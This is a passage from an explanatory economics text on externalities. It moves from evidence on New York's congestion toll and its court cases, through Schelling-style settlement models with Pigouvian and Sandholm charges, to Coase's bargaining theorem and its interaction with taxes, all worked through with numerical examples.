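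A rough calculation supports this. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the toll, counted 21 million fewer vehicles entering in the first ten months, a fall of 11 per cent (Spangler, 2026, *congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality*, Newsday). That is close to half a million a week. If their absence saved other drivers 544,000 hours a week, each vehicle had been costing other people about $45 of time, five times the $9 toll. Either New York should charge far more, or the estimate for the outer roads is too high.

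Other data on speeds in the zone are less encouraging. A presentation that the US Transportation Research Board (TRB) put online shows vehicles there moving only 1 per cent faster than in 2024, although entries fell by 8 to 14 per cent. Vital City, a New York policy journal, reached a similar view from taxi and Uber speeds. These are raw comparisons with the year before. They are consistent with an 11 per cent effect if traffic would otherwise have got worse, but also with an early gain that has since faded.

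Taxis may be part of the reason. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that the scheme falls mainly on private cars, which are a minority of the traffic in the zone. A taxi passenger pays 75 cents a trip and an Uber or Lyft passenger $1.50, so it takes twelve taxi trips to raise as much as one commuter who drives in and parks. Taxi trips have risen by 13 per cent, according to the TRB presentation, while Uber and Lyft trips have fallen by 6 per cent. Pandit (2025), in *Behavioral Responses to Time-Varying Congestion Pricing*, found that drivers shifted their trips only around 5 a.m. on weekdays, when the full price begins, and not around the other price changes.

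### Ambulances and air

Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, used about 1.6 million ambulance calls to compare those just south of 60th Street with those just north of it, before and after the toll began. They needed this comparison because the fire department had meanwhile told crews to take patients to the nearest hospital, which shortened trips on both sides. Passenger traffic near the boundary fell by about 21 per cent, and ambulance travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5 to 6 per cent. The method would have exaggerated the gain if drivers had moved a few streets north, but the researchers found little sign of that. If the toll also sped up streets north of the line, the true gain is larger than the estimate.

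The NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) compares a full year of measurements with a projection based on weather, past trends and a control site on the Van Wyck Expressway in Queens, where planners expected no change in traffic. The department found no significant change in air quality inside the zone, a weaker result than many supporters had hoped for. It also found no worsening in the neighbourhoods where residents had feared diverted trucks. The department explains that traffic produces only about 14 per cent of the city's fine-particle emissions, so reducing traffic by a tenth in one zone removes little of the pollution.

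Spangler mentions two studies that disagree. Researchers at Cornell University found that the daily peak of fine particles fell by 22 per cent, while a team that included a Columbia University researcher found a rise in a different measure in the South Bronx. The toll alone is unlikely to have caused the fall Cornell found, because traffic produces less than 22 per cent of emissions, though a daily peak can change more than an average.

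### Singapore, London and Stockholm

Singapore began charging drivers to enter its centre in 1975. *Congestion pricing reduces traffic and congestion*, a page on an advocacy wiki, reports that morning traffic there fell by about 76 per cent, but that the early charge mainly moved congestion to other times and places. In 1998 Singapore responded by switching to electronic charges for each passage, which raised the price on the routes and at the times drivers had moved to.

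London's 2003 charge cut traffic entering the centre by 18 per cent, according to the same page. Its effect on surrounding roads was similar to New York's. Herzog (2022), in *The City-Wide Effects of Tolling Downtown Drivers*, found less rush-hour traffic on the untolled roads that lead downtown. In Milan, however, Matthew Gibson and Maria Carnovale found more traffic on roads that drivers could use instead of going into the centre. The formula predicts both results, since the untolled roads in the London study lead to the tolled area and those in the Milan study are substitutes for it.

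*Congestion Pricing*, a study of Stockholm's commuters, describes how the city left two congested motorways, the Essinge bypass and the Lidingö route, out of its charge. Stockholm's clearest lesson for New York is that a charge can gain public support after it begins. In Stockholm, 36 per cent of residents supported the charge before it began, and 66 per cent did a year later. In December 2024, 29 per cent of New Yorkers supported their city's charge.

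### The toll in court

The New York toll has so far survived every serious legal challenge. In February 2025 the US Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, tried to withdraw the federal approval that it needs. In March 2026 Judge Lewis Liman ruled the attempt unlawful, calling it "arbitrary and capricious". *Congestion pricing lives on* (6sqft, 2026) notes that he did not bar future attempts. The government appealed in June. Its lawyers argue that the case belongs in a specialised court for contract claims and that an agency may in any case reconsider an approval (Colon, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*, 2026). The appeal was still open in November.

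In July 2026, the suburban counties of Rockland and Orange lost their bid to pause New York City's congestion toll. The appeals court saw no unconstitutional limit on the right to travel (Courthouse News, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*, 2026). Rockland had also argued that the toll was really a tax, which in New York only a legislature can impose. The judges answered that if it were a state tax, federal courts could not hear the case.

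On 18 November 2026, while its appeal was still pending, the federal government offered large cities $100 million for measures against congestion, including cordon charges. The MTA's chairman called the offer "a pretty remarkable about-face" (Nessen 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*).

### Harm that varies by place or crosses a border

A driver pays $9 whether the trip crosses a nearly jammed bridge or goes through a tunnel where one more car slows traffic less. Drivers who use the tolled tunnels get a credit, but it is based on the tunnel toll, not on congestion. When harm depends on location, any uniform rate charges too much for some trips relative to others.

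Suppose that two factories each earn 12x − x² from x tons of emissions. One stands beside a city, where each ton does 8 of harm, and the other on an empty coast, where each ton does 2. With a tax of 8 on the first and 2 on the second, they emit 2 and 5 tons, and their combined earnings minus the harm come to 29. The best single rate is the average, 5. Both factories then emit 3.5 tons, which is too much beside the city and too little on the coast, and the total drops to 24.5, still well above the 12 they reach with no tax. The loss from using a single rate grows with the square of the gap between the two harms, so it is small when the places are similar. A single rate also gives a firm looking for a site no reason to prefer the coast.

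Borders cause a different error. If half of the smoke from the factory beside the city drifts into the next country, a government that counts only the harm to its own residents sets a tax of 4 a ton, and the factory emits 4 tons where 2 would be best. The tax is too low by the share of the harm that crosses the border. If the harm spread evenly over ten countries, each would set a tenth of the right rate.

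A country that raises its tax alone can also push the activity over the border, as a toll pushes cars onto the free road. If each ton does 8 in harm, and half of every ton cut at home reappears in an untaxed factory abroad that does just as much harm, then even a government that cares about everyone should charge only 8 − ½ × 8 = 4 per ton.

A city may also charge too much, because it collects money from commuters who live and vote elsewhere. New York State is tempted to set its toll high because the toll New Jersey drivers pay funds its trains, but also to set it low because it has no reason to count the time the toll saves drivers who never leave northern New Jersey.

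A government with authority on both sides of the border can correct the tax rate. Without one, the two countries in the smoke example would have to negotiate. Cutting emissions from 4 tons to 2 costs the factory's country 4 and saves its neighbour 8, so any payment between 4 and 8 from the neighbour would leave both better off.

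## Can taxes correct where people choose to settle?

Taxes on music or traffic change how much people play or drive. Choosing where to live is different because everybody has to live somewhere, so only the arrangement of households can be better or worse. Each household's best location also depends on where the others live, so the same households can settle into very different patterns.

The American economist Thomas Schelling showed in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) that people can end up more segregated than they require. He wrote out a random line of 35 stars and 35 zeros, each representing a person who wants at least half of their eight nearest neighbours to be of their own kind. At the start, 26 of the 70 were dissatisfied. Schelling moved each of them to the nearest acceptable spot, and after two rounds everybody was content. By then the line had formed six clusters and 81.5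 per cent of neighbours were alike, though strict alternation would also have satisfied everyone. When he used counters to represent people on a board of 13 by 16 squares, the same demand led to neighbourhoods that were about 80 per cent alike, and 40 per cent of the counters had no neighbour of the other kind. When people asked for only about a third, the sorting was slight.

Nobody in this exercise wants separation. Even if the people on the line had preferred a mixture in which they weren't outnumbered, 30 of the 70 would still have ended up with no unlike neighbours. *Schelling Redux* (Dokumacı and Sandholm, 2007) cites surveys in which most people prefer more diverse neighbourhoods than American cities have. But the exercise can't show why any actual city is segregated. Schelling left out organised discrimination and income differences, and suggested that individual choice might rank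 only third, behind these two.

### Two blocks of flats

*Competition between collective and individual dynamics* (Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues, 2009) uses a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its residents are all alike and care only about how full their block is. Their payoff rises linearly from 0 in an empty block to 1 in a half-full one, then falls linearly to m in a full one. For example, there might be two blocks of 100 flats each, 100 residents in total and m = 0.5.

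| Residents in each block | Payoff in the fuller block | Payoff in the emptier block | Sum of payoffs | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 51 |
| 60 and 40 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 86 | 51.35 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 64 | 55.05 |
| 100 and 0 | 0.5 | – | 50 | 62.75 |

When 60 people live in one block and 40 in the other, a resident who moves to the fuller block raises their own payoff from 0.8 to 0.89. The 60 people already there lose 0.01 each and the 39 left behind lose 0.02 each, a total loss of about 1.4. The others have the same reason to move, and they follow until all 100 live in one block with a payoff of 0.5 each. Nobody then leaves, because living alone in the other block gives a payoff of only 0.02.

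An even split is also an equilibrium, since anyone who moved would drop from 1 to 0.99, but it is fragile. If two people move by mistake, the 48 left behind have 0.96 each and could have 0.97 in the other block, while the 52 there would gain nothing by moving back. People then start leaving the smaller block without any further mistakes.

The last column of the table explains the direction of the slide. If each block is filled one resident at a time, the payoffs that residents have on arrival can be added up. Whenever somebody moves, this sum changes by exactly the mover's own gain. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley (1996) called a function with this property a potential, and a game that has one a potential game. Self-interested moves always raise the potential and stop at a peak. Here the potential is highest in the arrangement where the residents' final payoffs have the lowest sum.

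### How much of the tax is enough?

Suppose movers must pay a share α of the net loss they cause to others, and receive the same share of any net gain. When 60 people live in one block and 40 in the other, a share of 7 per cent is enough to bring them back to an even split. Once all 100 live in one block, the first person to leave loses 0.48 and benefits the others by 0.99, so the share must be nearly half to make leaving worthwhile. With a share between these two figures, the result depends on where people start.

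Grauwin and colleagues remove this dependence by letting residents occasionally make a move that is bad for them, and then asking where the city spends its time in the long run. Their city has many blocks and is half full overall. Without a tax, people crowd into some blocks and leave the others empty. In one simulation with m = 0.5, all 1,800 residents gathered in 20 of the 36 blocks, which were 90 per cent full. The long-run result is half-full blocks everywhere once the share reaches

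α = 1/(3 − 2m).

To see where this comes from, compare blocks just over half full with an empty block that people might settle.

1. Someone who leaves a block just over half full gives up a payoff of 1. The departure is worth 1 − m in total to those who stay, so the mover receives α(1 − m).
2. People who settle the empty block until it is half full have payoffs on arrival that rise from 0 to 1, an average of ½. Each also benefits those who came earlier, again by ½ on average, and receives α/2 for it.
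3. Settling the new block pays on average if ½ + α/2 + α(1 − m) is at least 1, which gives the formula.

The first people to settle an empty block still lose by moving there, so the model has to include occasional mistakes. For m = 0.5 the threshold is half the full tax, which matches the two-block example only by coincidence. Below the threshold, the outcome improves gradually as the tax rises. At a quarter of the full tax, the same equations give occupied blocks that are 67 per cent full and a payoff of 0.83. Above the threshold, a higher tax changes nothing.

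Grauwin and colleagues were surprised that less than the full Pigouvian tax could be enough. When a full block is worth nothing, a third of the tax is sufficient. A partial charge on location can work because it only has to make the right block the better choice. In the musician's case, half the tax led to four and a half hours of playing instead of three, because hours can vary in small steps and every error in the tax changes the result.

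The less people mind crowding, the higher the tax needed to change where they settle. If a full block is worth 0.8, a tax below 20 per cent of the full tax has no effect, and reaching the optimum takes 71 per cent. In simulations with red and green residents who care how many of their own colour live nearby, Grauwin and colleagues again found segregation with no tax and mixing with the full tax. *Dynamic models of residential segregation* (Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen, 2009), a working paper on Schelling's two-group model, reports that even a low tax can substantially reduce segregation in some circumstances.

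### A few altruists

An alternative to a tax, which makes everyone count part of their effect on others, is for a few people to count all of it. *Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model* (Jensen, Matreux and colleagues, 2018) models a city that is 40 per cent full, where a full block is worth 0. Egoists alone end up with a payoff of about 0.59. The paper then adds altruists, who move only when doing so raises everyone's total payoff.

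The altruists leave the crowded blocks, where their departure helps many neighbours, and gather in one emptier block. Once that block is about 30 per cent full, it becomes more attractive than the crowded ones, and egoists begin to move in. When it passes half full, the altruists leave and start again somewhere else. In each round some egoists leave the crowded blocks, until the average payoff is close to 1.

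The number of altruists required is half the capacity of one block, however large the city is. With 36 blocks of 225 flats, that is about 113 people out of 3,240. An authority might get a similar effect by paying a small group of pioneers instead of taxing everybody, but Jensen and colleagues warn against applying the model directly, because real people anticipate what others will do and disagree about which arrangement is best.

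The result also depends on how the blocks connect. In *Intriguing effects of underlying star topology in Schelling's model with blocks*, Su, Xiong and Zhang (2020) linked the blocks in a star, with one central block joined to all the others. Egoists then reached the best arrangement on their own, and adding altruists gradually lowered the average payoff. A later model, *Dynamical cooperation model for mitigating the segregation phase in Schelling's model* (2022), lets the degree of cooperation change over time, with tax policy as a possible application.

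### A charge that follows behaviour

The charge in the two-block example depends on the harm a mover does at the time. The standard Pigouvian tax is instead fixed at the harm done at the optimum, and in this example it has no effect. At the optimum of 50 and 50 the blocks are identical, so the tax is the same in both and doesn't affect a resident's choice between them. The even split remains an equilibrium, but so does everybody living in one block, and from 60 and 40 people still move towards that outcome as they did without the tax.

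The economist William Sandholm noted that when people benefit from making the same choice, a tax or subsidy based on the best outcome almost always leaves more than one equilibrium. For example, if everybody gains from using the same word-processing format, a subsidy based on the best format makes its universal use an equilibrium, but universal use of a worse format can be one too.

Sandholm (2004), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, proposed that the authority always charge people for the harm they are doing now:

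charge on player i = the others' total payoff if i were absent − their total payoff with i present.

Suppose 60 people live in one of the two blocks and 40 in the other. Someone who moves from the emptier block to the fuller one gains 0.09 from the move itself, but pays a charge of 0.60 there and gives up a subsidy of 0.78, ending up 1.29 worse off. The sum of everyone's payoffs falls by the same 1.29, from 86 to 84.71. The charge makes the sum of payoffs the potential, so each self-interested move now raises the total. If all 100 live in one block, each gets a payoff of 0.5 before paying a charge of 0.99, and does better by leaving. Residents move out one by one until the blocks are even. Everyone then receives a subsidy of 0.98, which the authority can recover through an equal fixed charge on all residents, provided that nobody leaves the city to avoid it.

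The authority does not need to know the best arrangement in advance. Some residents may prefer one block because it is near their work, and the charge still leads to the right split without anyone reporting their preferences. Sandholm's result does require several things:

- The authority knows how crowding affects people in general, and can see how many choose each place.
- Private preferences add to the payoff separately and do not depend on what others do.
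- People tend to switch to whatever currently pays better.
- The sum of payoffs has no lesser peak where people could get stuck.

To guarantee the last condition, Sandholm assumes that the total payoff from the effects people have on one another is concave, meaning that its graph never curves upwards. This assumption holds on roads where each extra car adds at least as much delay as the one before. It often fails for housing, because people like having some neighbours.

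If a full block is worth 0.8, the charge does not get people to leave it. With all 100 people in one block, each gets 0.8 and pays about 0.4, which leaves more than the 0.02 they would get by living alone. The total payoff is 80 with everyone in one block and 100 at the even split, but it falls to 77.5 in between. About thirteen people have to move against their own interest before the next person gains by moving.

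Sandholm (2005), in *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*, relies on mistakes to get across such gaps. Players usually choose what pays best but sometimes choose something worse, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the long run, the time spent in an arrangement s is proportional to

e^(U(s)/η),

where U(s) is the sum of payoffs and η measures how often people err. As η shrinks, the highest peak takes up nearly all the time. The weakness, which Sandholm acknowledges, is how long this takes. With ten times as many flats and residents, about 125 people would have to err at nearly the same time, and the expected wait can grow exponentially with the population. It may be much shorter if people respond mainly to those nearby, because a good arrangement can then start in one place and spread, but Sandholm left the proof for such cases to future research.

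A charge that changes whenever a neighbour moves is also awkward for households, because they choose a home for years. It suits roads better, since drivers choose again every day and electronic tolls can vary with traffic. In *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, Sandholm shows that a road authority can let tolls vary until traffic settles and then freeze them, and traffic will still return to the best pattern after a disturbance. But freezing the charges on the two blocks at the even split would make them equal again, so a few mistaken moves could restart the slide.

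### Taxing a mixed neighbourhood

Dokumacı and Sandholm apply taxes to another of Schelling's models, in which people choose whether to live in a particular neighbourhood. Each person has a tolerance, the highest ratio of other-group to own-group residents they will accept. In one example there are 100 white and 50 black people, with tolerances spread evenly from 0 to 5. Without a tax, any small disturbance tips a mixed neighbourhood into one almost entirely white or almost entirely black.

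The tax in this example starts when the neighbourhood has 70 residents and rises to 2, in the same units as tolerance, at 80. If both groups pay it, the population stops growing at about 76, but white residents keep replacing black residents until almost none are left. If the tax on black residents starts only at 80, the neighbourhood settles at 40 of each. If their tax starts at 70 but rises a tenth as fast, the neighbourhood settles at about 44 white and 36 black residents, which is also stable.

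The unequal taxes preserve the mixture because they limit how many people from the larger group move in, which would otherwise drive out the smaller group. However, a housing tax that depends on race would conflict with discrimination law in many countries. The equal tax would be easier to defend, but it limits the crowding without preserving the mixture.

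## What did Coase show about bargaining between neighbours?

Every tax discussed so far needs an authority to work out the harm and collect the money. Ronald Coase, a British economist who moved to the United States in 1951, asked when the people concerned could manage without one. He came to the question through radio. Stations that broadcast on the same or adjoining frequencies interfere with each other, and in the 1950s the US Federal Communications Commission prevented this by deciding who could broadcast. Essential Scholars (2023), a series of introductions to economic thinkers, reports that under this system established stations opposed newcomers, the commission rarely let them in, and much of the available capacity went unused.

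In 1951 a law student, Leo Herzel, suggested that the commission lease channels to the highest bidder. Coase liked the idea but told an audience in 1956 that he was not ready to recommend it, because a bidder's price for one channel does not reflect interference with the next. He answered this objection in a 1959 article on the commission, arguing that if stations held clear rights that they could sell, a station that suffered interference could pay to end it.

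*What Happened on Blackstone Avenue?* (Medema, 2024) uses archival letters to reconstruct what happened next. Aaron Director, the journal's editor, accepted Coase's argument only where the amount of harm was fixed. If harm grew with output and the law did not hold a noisy confectioner liable, Director wrote, there would be "too many confectioners and too few doctors". Coase refused to cut the passage, saying that if it was an error, it was an interesting one.

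Some months later, Coase defended the argument at Director's house in Chicago before about twenty economists, including Milton Friedman. George Stigler, who was there, later recalled that the group voted twenty to one against Coase at the start and twenty-one to none for him at the end. Coase said that nobody had voted, but agreed that he had persuaded the group. Medema thinks they needed less persuading than the legend suggests, since Director had already accepted the simplest case in his letters. Director asked for a fuller version, which Coase published as *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960).

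### Harm in both directions

Preventing a harm usually harms somebody else. Silencing a musician, for example, protects the neighbours but harms the musician. Coase therefore wanted to know which harm was more serious, and thought it a mistake to start by asking how to restrain the musician.

Coase discussed *Bryant v Lefever*, an English case from the 1870s. A man rebuilt his house with a higher wall and stacked timber on the roof, and his neighbour's chimneys began to smoke. The appeal judges held that the neighbour had caused the nuisance by lighting fires. Coase argued that both men had caused it, because removing either the wall or the fires would have stopped the smoke, and that the economic problem was to find the cheaper change.

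This may be the article's most controversial idea, but it treats the two sides alike only in adding up gains and losses. Someone who believes that people have a moral right to quiet at home can accept that calculation and still want the musician to pay.

In *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879), a confectioner in Wigmore Street, London, had used a large mortar and pestle in the same spot for more than sixty years. A doctor lived behind the shop for eight years without trouble, then built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen. The noise kept him from listening to his patients' chests, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop.

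In 1959, Coase supposed that the noise cost the doctor $200 and that stopping cost the confectioner $100. The doctor, having won, would want at least $200 to allow the noise, and the confectioner would offer at most $100, so the machines would stay silent. Had the confectioner won, the doctor would have paid between $100 and $200 for silence. If the noise had cost the doctor only $60, the machines would have run under either ruling. So if bargaining were free, the judges were deciding only who would have to pay, though they thought they were deciding how people would use the land.

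### Cattle and crops

The court case is a choice between noise and silence. Coase needed a harm that could vary to answer Director, and he used an example from Director's letter, in which a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's field. The crop sells for $1 a ton, and a fence would cost $9 a year. Coase gave the crop losses in the table below but no figures for the meat, so suppose that successive steers add $5, $4, $2 and $1 to the rancher's profit, and that the field earns the farmer $20 before any damage.

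| Steers | Profit from meat | Crops lost | Profit minus crops lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $1 | $4 |
| 2 | $9 | $3 | $6 |
| 3 | $11 | $6 | $5 |
| 4 | $12 | $10 | $2 |

If the rancher must pay for damage, the third steer brings in $2 and costs $3 in damage, so the rancher keeps two. A rancher who owes nothing would keep four, and the farmer would put up the $9 fence to avoid $10 of damage. With only two steers, the farmer would lose $3 instead of $9, saving $6, and the rancher would give up $3 of profit. Any payment between $3 and $6 from the farmer to the rancher leaves both better off, so the herd again falls to two. It falls no further, because giving up the second steer would cost the rancher $4 and save the farmer only $2.

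Director had expected a rancher who owed nothing to ignore the damage. Coase answered that a payment the rancher turns down is also a cost. Keeping the third steer costs the rancher $3 either way, as damages owed to the farmer or as money the farmer would otherwise have paid. Coase later remembered that the economist Arnold Harberger was the first to see this point during the evening in Chicago.

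Sometimes the farmer should stop planting. Suppose the crop sells for $12 and costs $10 to grow, and that the cattle destroy $3 of it but are worth keeping even at that cost. A rancher who must pay for the damage does better to offer the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the field unplanted. If the rancher owes nothing, the farmer would lose $1 by planting, so he wouldn't plant. If the rancher had to pay but such deals were banned, the farmer would keep growing a crop that isn't worth growing.

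### The musician and the neighbour make a deal

Economists now call this Coasean bargaining, a private agreement, with payments, between those who cause a spillover and those who bear it. If the musician has the right to play, the neighbour can buy hours of quiet one at a time. The sixth, fifth and fourth hours of playing each cost the neighbour more than they are worth to the musician, so both can gain from a deal on all three. The third hour is worth 7 to the musician and costs the neighbour only 5, so the musician keeps it. As before, the total price of the three hours lies between 9 and 27.

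If the neighbour can forbid playing, the musician starts from silence and buys the first three hours. Those hours are worth 27 to the musician and cost the neighbour 9, so the price again lies between 9 and 27. The two ranges match only because of the numbers in this example. Suppose the pair settle in the middle, at 18.

| | Musician has the right to play | Neighbour has the right to forbid |
|---|---|---|
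| Hours without a deal | 6 | 0 |
| Total without a deal | 0 | 0 |
| Hours with a deal | 3 | 3 |
| Payment | 18 to the musician | 18 to the neighbour |
| Musician's payoff | 45 | 9 |
| Neighbour's payoff | −27 | 9 |
| Total with a deal | 18 | 18 |

Bargaining adds 18 in both cases, and having the right is worth 36 to either side. The musician's payoffs of 45 and 9 are the same as under the subsidy and the tax of 6 an hour. But with bargaining, the money stays between the two neighbours, and nobody outside the building has to know what the music is worth or how much harm it does.

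### The proof

Let B(h) be what h hours of playing are worth to the musician and D(h) the harm to the neighbour. The neighbour pays the musician m, which is negative if the money goes the other way. With quasilinear payoffs, the musician ends with B(h) + m and the neighbour with −D(h) − m. The payment cancels in the sum, which is

S(h) = B(h) − D(h).

1. Suppose the two are about to agree on h hours, although some other number h* would give a larger sum. Call the difference G = S(h*) − S(h).
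2. They could switch to h* hours and raise the payment to the musician by B(h) − B(h*) + G/2.
3. The musician's payoff then rises by G/2, because the first part of the extra payment exactly covers the change in what the music is worth.
4. The neighbour's payoff rises by the rest of G, which is also G/2.

Both prefer the switch, so two people who take every available shared gain will always settle on the number of hours that maximises S. The law affects the payment, because it determines what each person gets if the talks fail, but S doesn't depend on it. If S has a single highest point, the hours are the same whoever holds the right.

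The proof assumes that there are only two people and that they will agree whenever both can gain. A neighbour who holds out for nearly all of the 18 could still prevent a deal. David Cavers, a Harvard law professor, told Coase that payments for restraint would invite a kind of blackmail, in which people threatened a nuisance in order to be paid off. Director imagined an industry producing vibrations for this purpose. Coase replied in 1960 that such threats come before an agreement and do not change the eventual outcome. His reply doesn't cover money spent on making the threats believable, which he had conceded in a 1959 footnote was a waste.

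Later writers found that Coase's result depends on whether newcomers can join in. If only the flat next door is close enough to disturb the neighbour, the prospect of payment raises the rent on that flat but doesn't attract more musicians to the building. If anyone could set up a drum kit in the courtyard, the neighbour would have to pay each new drummer, and bargaining would no longer lead to the best outcome.

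### What the theorem says

Stigler named the result the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. Coase had not called it a theorem, and economists have since stated it in dozens of ways that do not all agree. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, separates two claims. One is that bargaining leads to an efficient outcome, and the other is that this outcome is the same whoever held the right at the start. His careful version is as follows:

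- **Efficiency.** If people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they reach an efficient use of resources, whoever holds the rights at first.
- **Invariance.** That use is also the same whoever holds the rights, provided that payoffs are "uniformly affine" in private goods and that no one is too poor to pay what a thing is worth to them.

Payoffs are uniformly affine when a given level of the activity multiplies the value of money by the same factor for everyone. Quasilinear payoffs, in which the factor is always 1, are the simplest case. Costless bargaining is also a strong assumption. In Medema's version, it means that rights are complete and everyone knows everything relevant, including how much their neighbours value quiet.

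Wealth can make the second claim false while the first still holds. Suppose an evening of drumming is worth 70 to a musician. The neighbour has 100 to spend and enjoys money twice as much in a quiet home, so having 50 with quiet is as good as having 100 with noise. If the musician has the right to drum, the neighbour will pay at most 50 for silence, and the drumming goes ahead. If the neighbour has the right to silence, having 100 with quiet is as good as having 200 with noise, so the neighbour wants at least 100 to give up that right. The musician won't pay that much, and the evening is silent.

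Both outcomes are efficient, because no further deal could benefit both people. They differ because the right to silence is a form of wealth, and this neighbour spends part of any extra wealth on quiet. If silence doubled the value of money to the musician as well, the condition for invariance would hold, so the law would not affect the outcome.

A shortage of cash has a similar effect even when payoffs are quasilinear. If the musician has the right to play and the neighbour has only 5 to offer, the musician cuts back from six hours to about three and three quarters. If the neighbour holds the right, they still agree on three hours.

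Coase later said that such effects were normally too small to matter. This is reasonable for two businesses, since a farmer who pays $4 to avoid $6 of damage ends up with more money and could borrow the $4. It is less convincing for people bargaining over their homes or health, where the right may be worth a large share of everything they own. Medema adds that a theorem cannot rest on the effects being "normally" small.

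### When bargaining costs something

Negotiation takes up only 14 of the 44 pages in Coase's article. Most of the rest considers what happens when there are transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating, writing the agreement and enforcing it. If a settlement between the doctor and the confectioner cost $120 to arrange, more than the $100 they could gain from it, they would not settle, and the court's ruling would decide whether the machines ran. Coase thought that judges in such cases should consider the economic consequences.

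Coase's 1959 article claimed too much when it said that the result would be the same, whoever started with the right, as long as the negotiation was worth its cost. Duncan Black, a friend and fellow economist, warned him by letter that different starting points would involve different legal costs and could lead to different results. The musician's case shows that Black was right. Suppose each hour that changes hands costs 2 to negotiate and enforce. If the musician has the right to play, the neighbour pays to reduce the playing only to three and a half hours. If the neighbour has the right to quiet, the musician buys only two and a half hours of playing. In 1960 Coase assumed that bargaining was free.

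He then compared bargaining with the alternatives. A landlord who owned both flats could set the hours in the leases, as the owner of a large building often does. A government could impose a rule, which spares people the negotiation but applies even where it makes no sense. Or people could leave the problem alone, which Coase thought would often cost least. Each option has its own costs, so it is wrong to compare an imperfect bargain with an ideal tax. For example, if the deal between the musician and the neighbour costs 10 to write and enforce, it leaves 18 − 10 = 8. A crude house rule of at most four hours a day gives a total of 16, and if it costs 3 to enforce, it leaves 13.

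Coase believed that economists had overestimated the benefits of regulation, but he added that only a study of actual cases could show where regulation should stop. Libecap (2016), in *Coasean Bargaining to Address Environmental Externalities*, applies the same test to regulation, taxes and trading, and includes the cost of lobbying over the rules.

### Coase against Pigou

Coase also argued that a tax on the polluter can be wasteful. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year, and a device that prevents it costs $90. A $100 tax on the smoke would lead the factory to buy the device. But if the residents could avoid the damage for $40 by moving or taking precautions, the tax would waste $50. Coase suggested that an authority that taxed the factory would also have to tax the residents for the costs their presence imposes on the factory.

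The example is an objection to a tax set at the damage residents would suffer if they did nothing to avoid the smoke. The correct Pigouvian rate is the harm at the social optimum, which is zero here because the residents would have moved out of the smoke's way. If the tax followed the actual damage from year to year, the outcome would depend on who acted first. Once the residents had adjusted, the factory would owe nothing and would have no reason to buy the device. Once the factory had bought it, the residents would have no reason to adjust. To choose the right rate in advance, the authority needs to know the residents' $40 cost of adjusting, and Coase could not imagine how it would collect this information.

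Coase also argued that a tax would draw too many people to the factory's neighbourhood, because each newcomer increases the damage and therefore the tax, which makes the factory cut its smoke further. This objection is weaker. At the best level of smoke, a slightly larger cut costs the factory about as much as it saves the people already living there. One more resident therefore imposes almost no net cost on the factory and existing residents combined, and bears the harm they suffer from the remaining smoke themselves.

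Baumol made the main reply to Coase in 1972. He granted that bargaining could work between a few people but held that serious pollution involves too many. Coase had said much the same in 1959 about smoke that reaches many people, and in 1960 he thought government regulation was particularly likely to help in such cases. The two disagreed mostly about whether spillovers typically affect a few people or many. According to Deryugina and colleagues, most environmental economics textbooks side with Baumol and stress that the Coase theorem has limited use, though three present bargaining as a practical policy.

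### A tax and a bargain together

If both remedies are available, using them together can be worse than using either alone. Buchanan and Stubblebine pointed this out in 1962, and Ralph Turvey, a former student of Coase's, developed it in 1963. Suppose the musician pays a tax of 6 an hour and so plays for three hours, which is the best amount. The neighbour still suffers and can still offer money for less. Another hour is now worth 12 − 2h − 6 to the musician and costs the neighbour 2h, so the two will keep bargaining until

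6 − 2h = 2h,

which gives h = 1.5.

| | Tax alone | Tax and bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 3 | 1.5 |
| Value of the music | 27 | 15.75 |
| Harm to the neighbour | 9 | 2.25 |
| Total | 18 | 13.5 |
| Of which tax revenue | 18 | 9 |
| Left for the two of them | 0 | 4.5 |

The pair gain 4.5 by cutting back, but only because they avoid 9 in tax. The authority loses that 9, so the total falls by 4.5. The tax and the neighbour's offer in effect charge the musician twice for the same harm.

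If the neighbour received the tax revenue, neither side would want to change anything. The neighbour would collect 6 for each hour of music and suffer marginal harm of 2h, and so would be happiest with exactly three hours. But paying the neighbour conflicts with Baumol's rule against compensating victims. Whether to pay the victim therefore depends partly on whether the two sides are likely to bargain.

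A limit of three hours avoids the problem, because the musician saves no tax by playing less. At three hours the musician would want at least 6 an hour to cut back further, and the neighbour would pay at most 6. *Policy Instrument Choice with Coasean Provision of Public Goods* (Costello and Kotchen, 2020) extends this to pollution that affects many people, where some citizens pay for extra reductions and others free ride. A tax set without allowing for these payments leads to too little pollution, while a cap with auctioned permits does not. Polluters and citizens still prefer the tax, because the government bears the loss. If the regulator expects the payments and sets a lower tax, either policy can reach the best outcome. When the regulator is unsure what cutting pollution will cost, private payments strengthen the case for a tax, because they make up for part of the error if the rate is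 too low.

### When the right itself is in dispute

In these examples both sides already know who holds the right. MacKenzie and Ohndorf (2016), in *Coasean bargaining in the presence of Pigouvian taxation*, suppose instead that the two sides first have to fight over it, in court or by lobbying. In their main model each side spends money that it can't recover, and the bigger spender wins. The two sides together spend, on average, as much as the right is worth to one of them. If the musician and the neighbour split the gains from bargaining evenly, they spend a total of 36 on average, twice what the bargain can add.

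A tax reduces the value of the right the neighbours are bargaining over. With a tax of 6 an hour, the right to decide about the music is worth only 9.

| | No tax | Tax of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours after bargaining | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total before the cost of the dispute | 18 | 13.5 |
| Average spending on the dispute | 36 | 9 |
| Total after the dispute | −18 | 4.5 |

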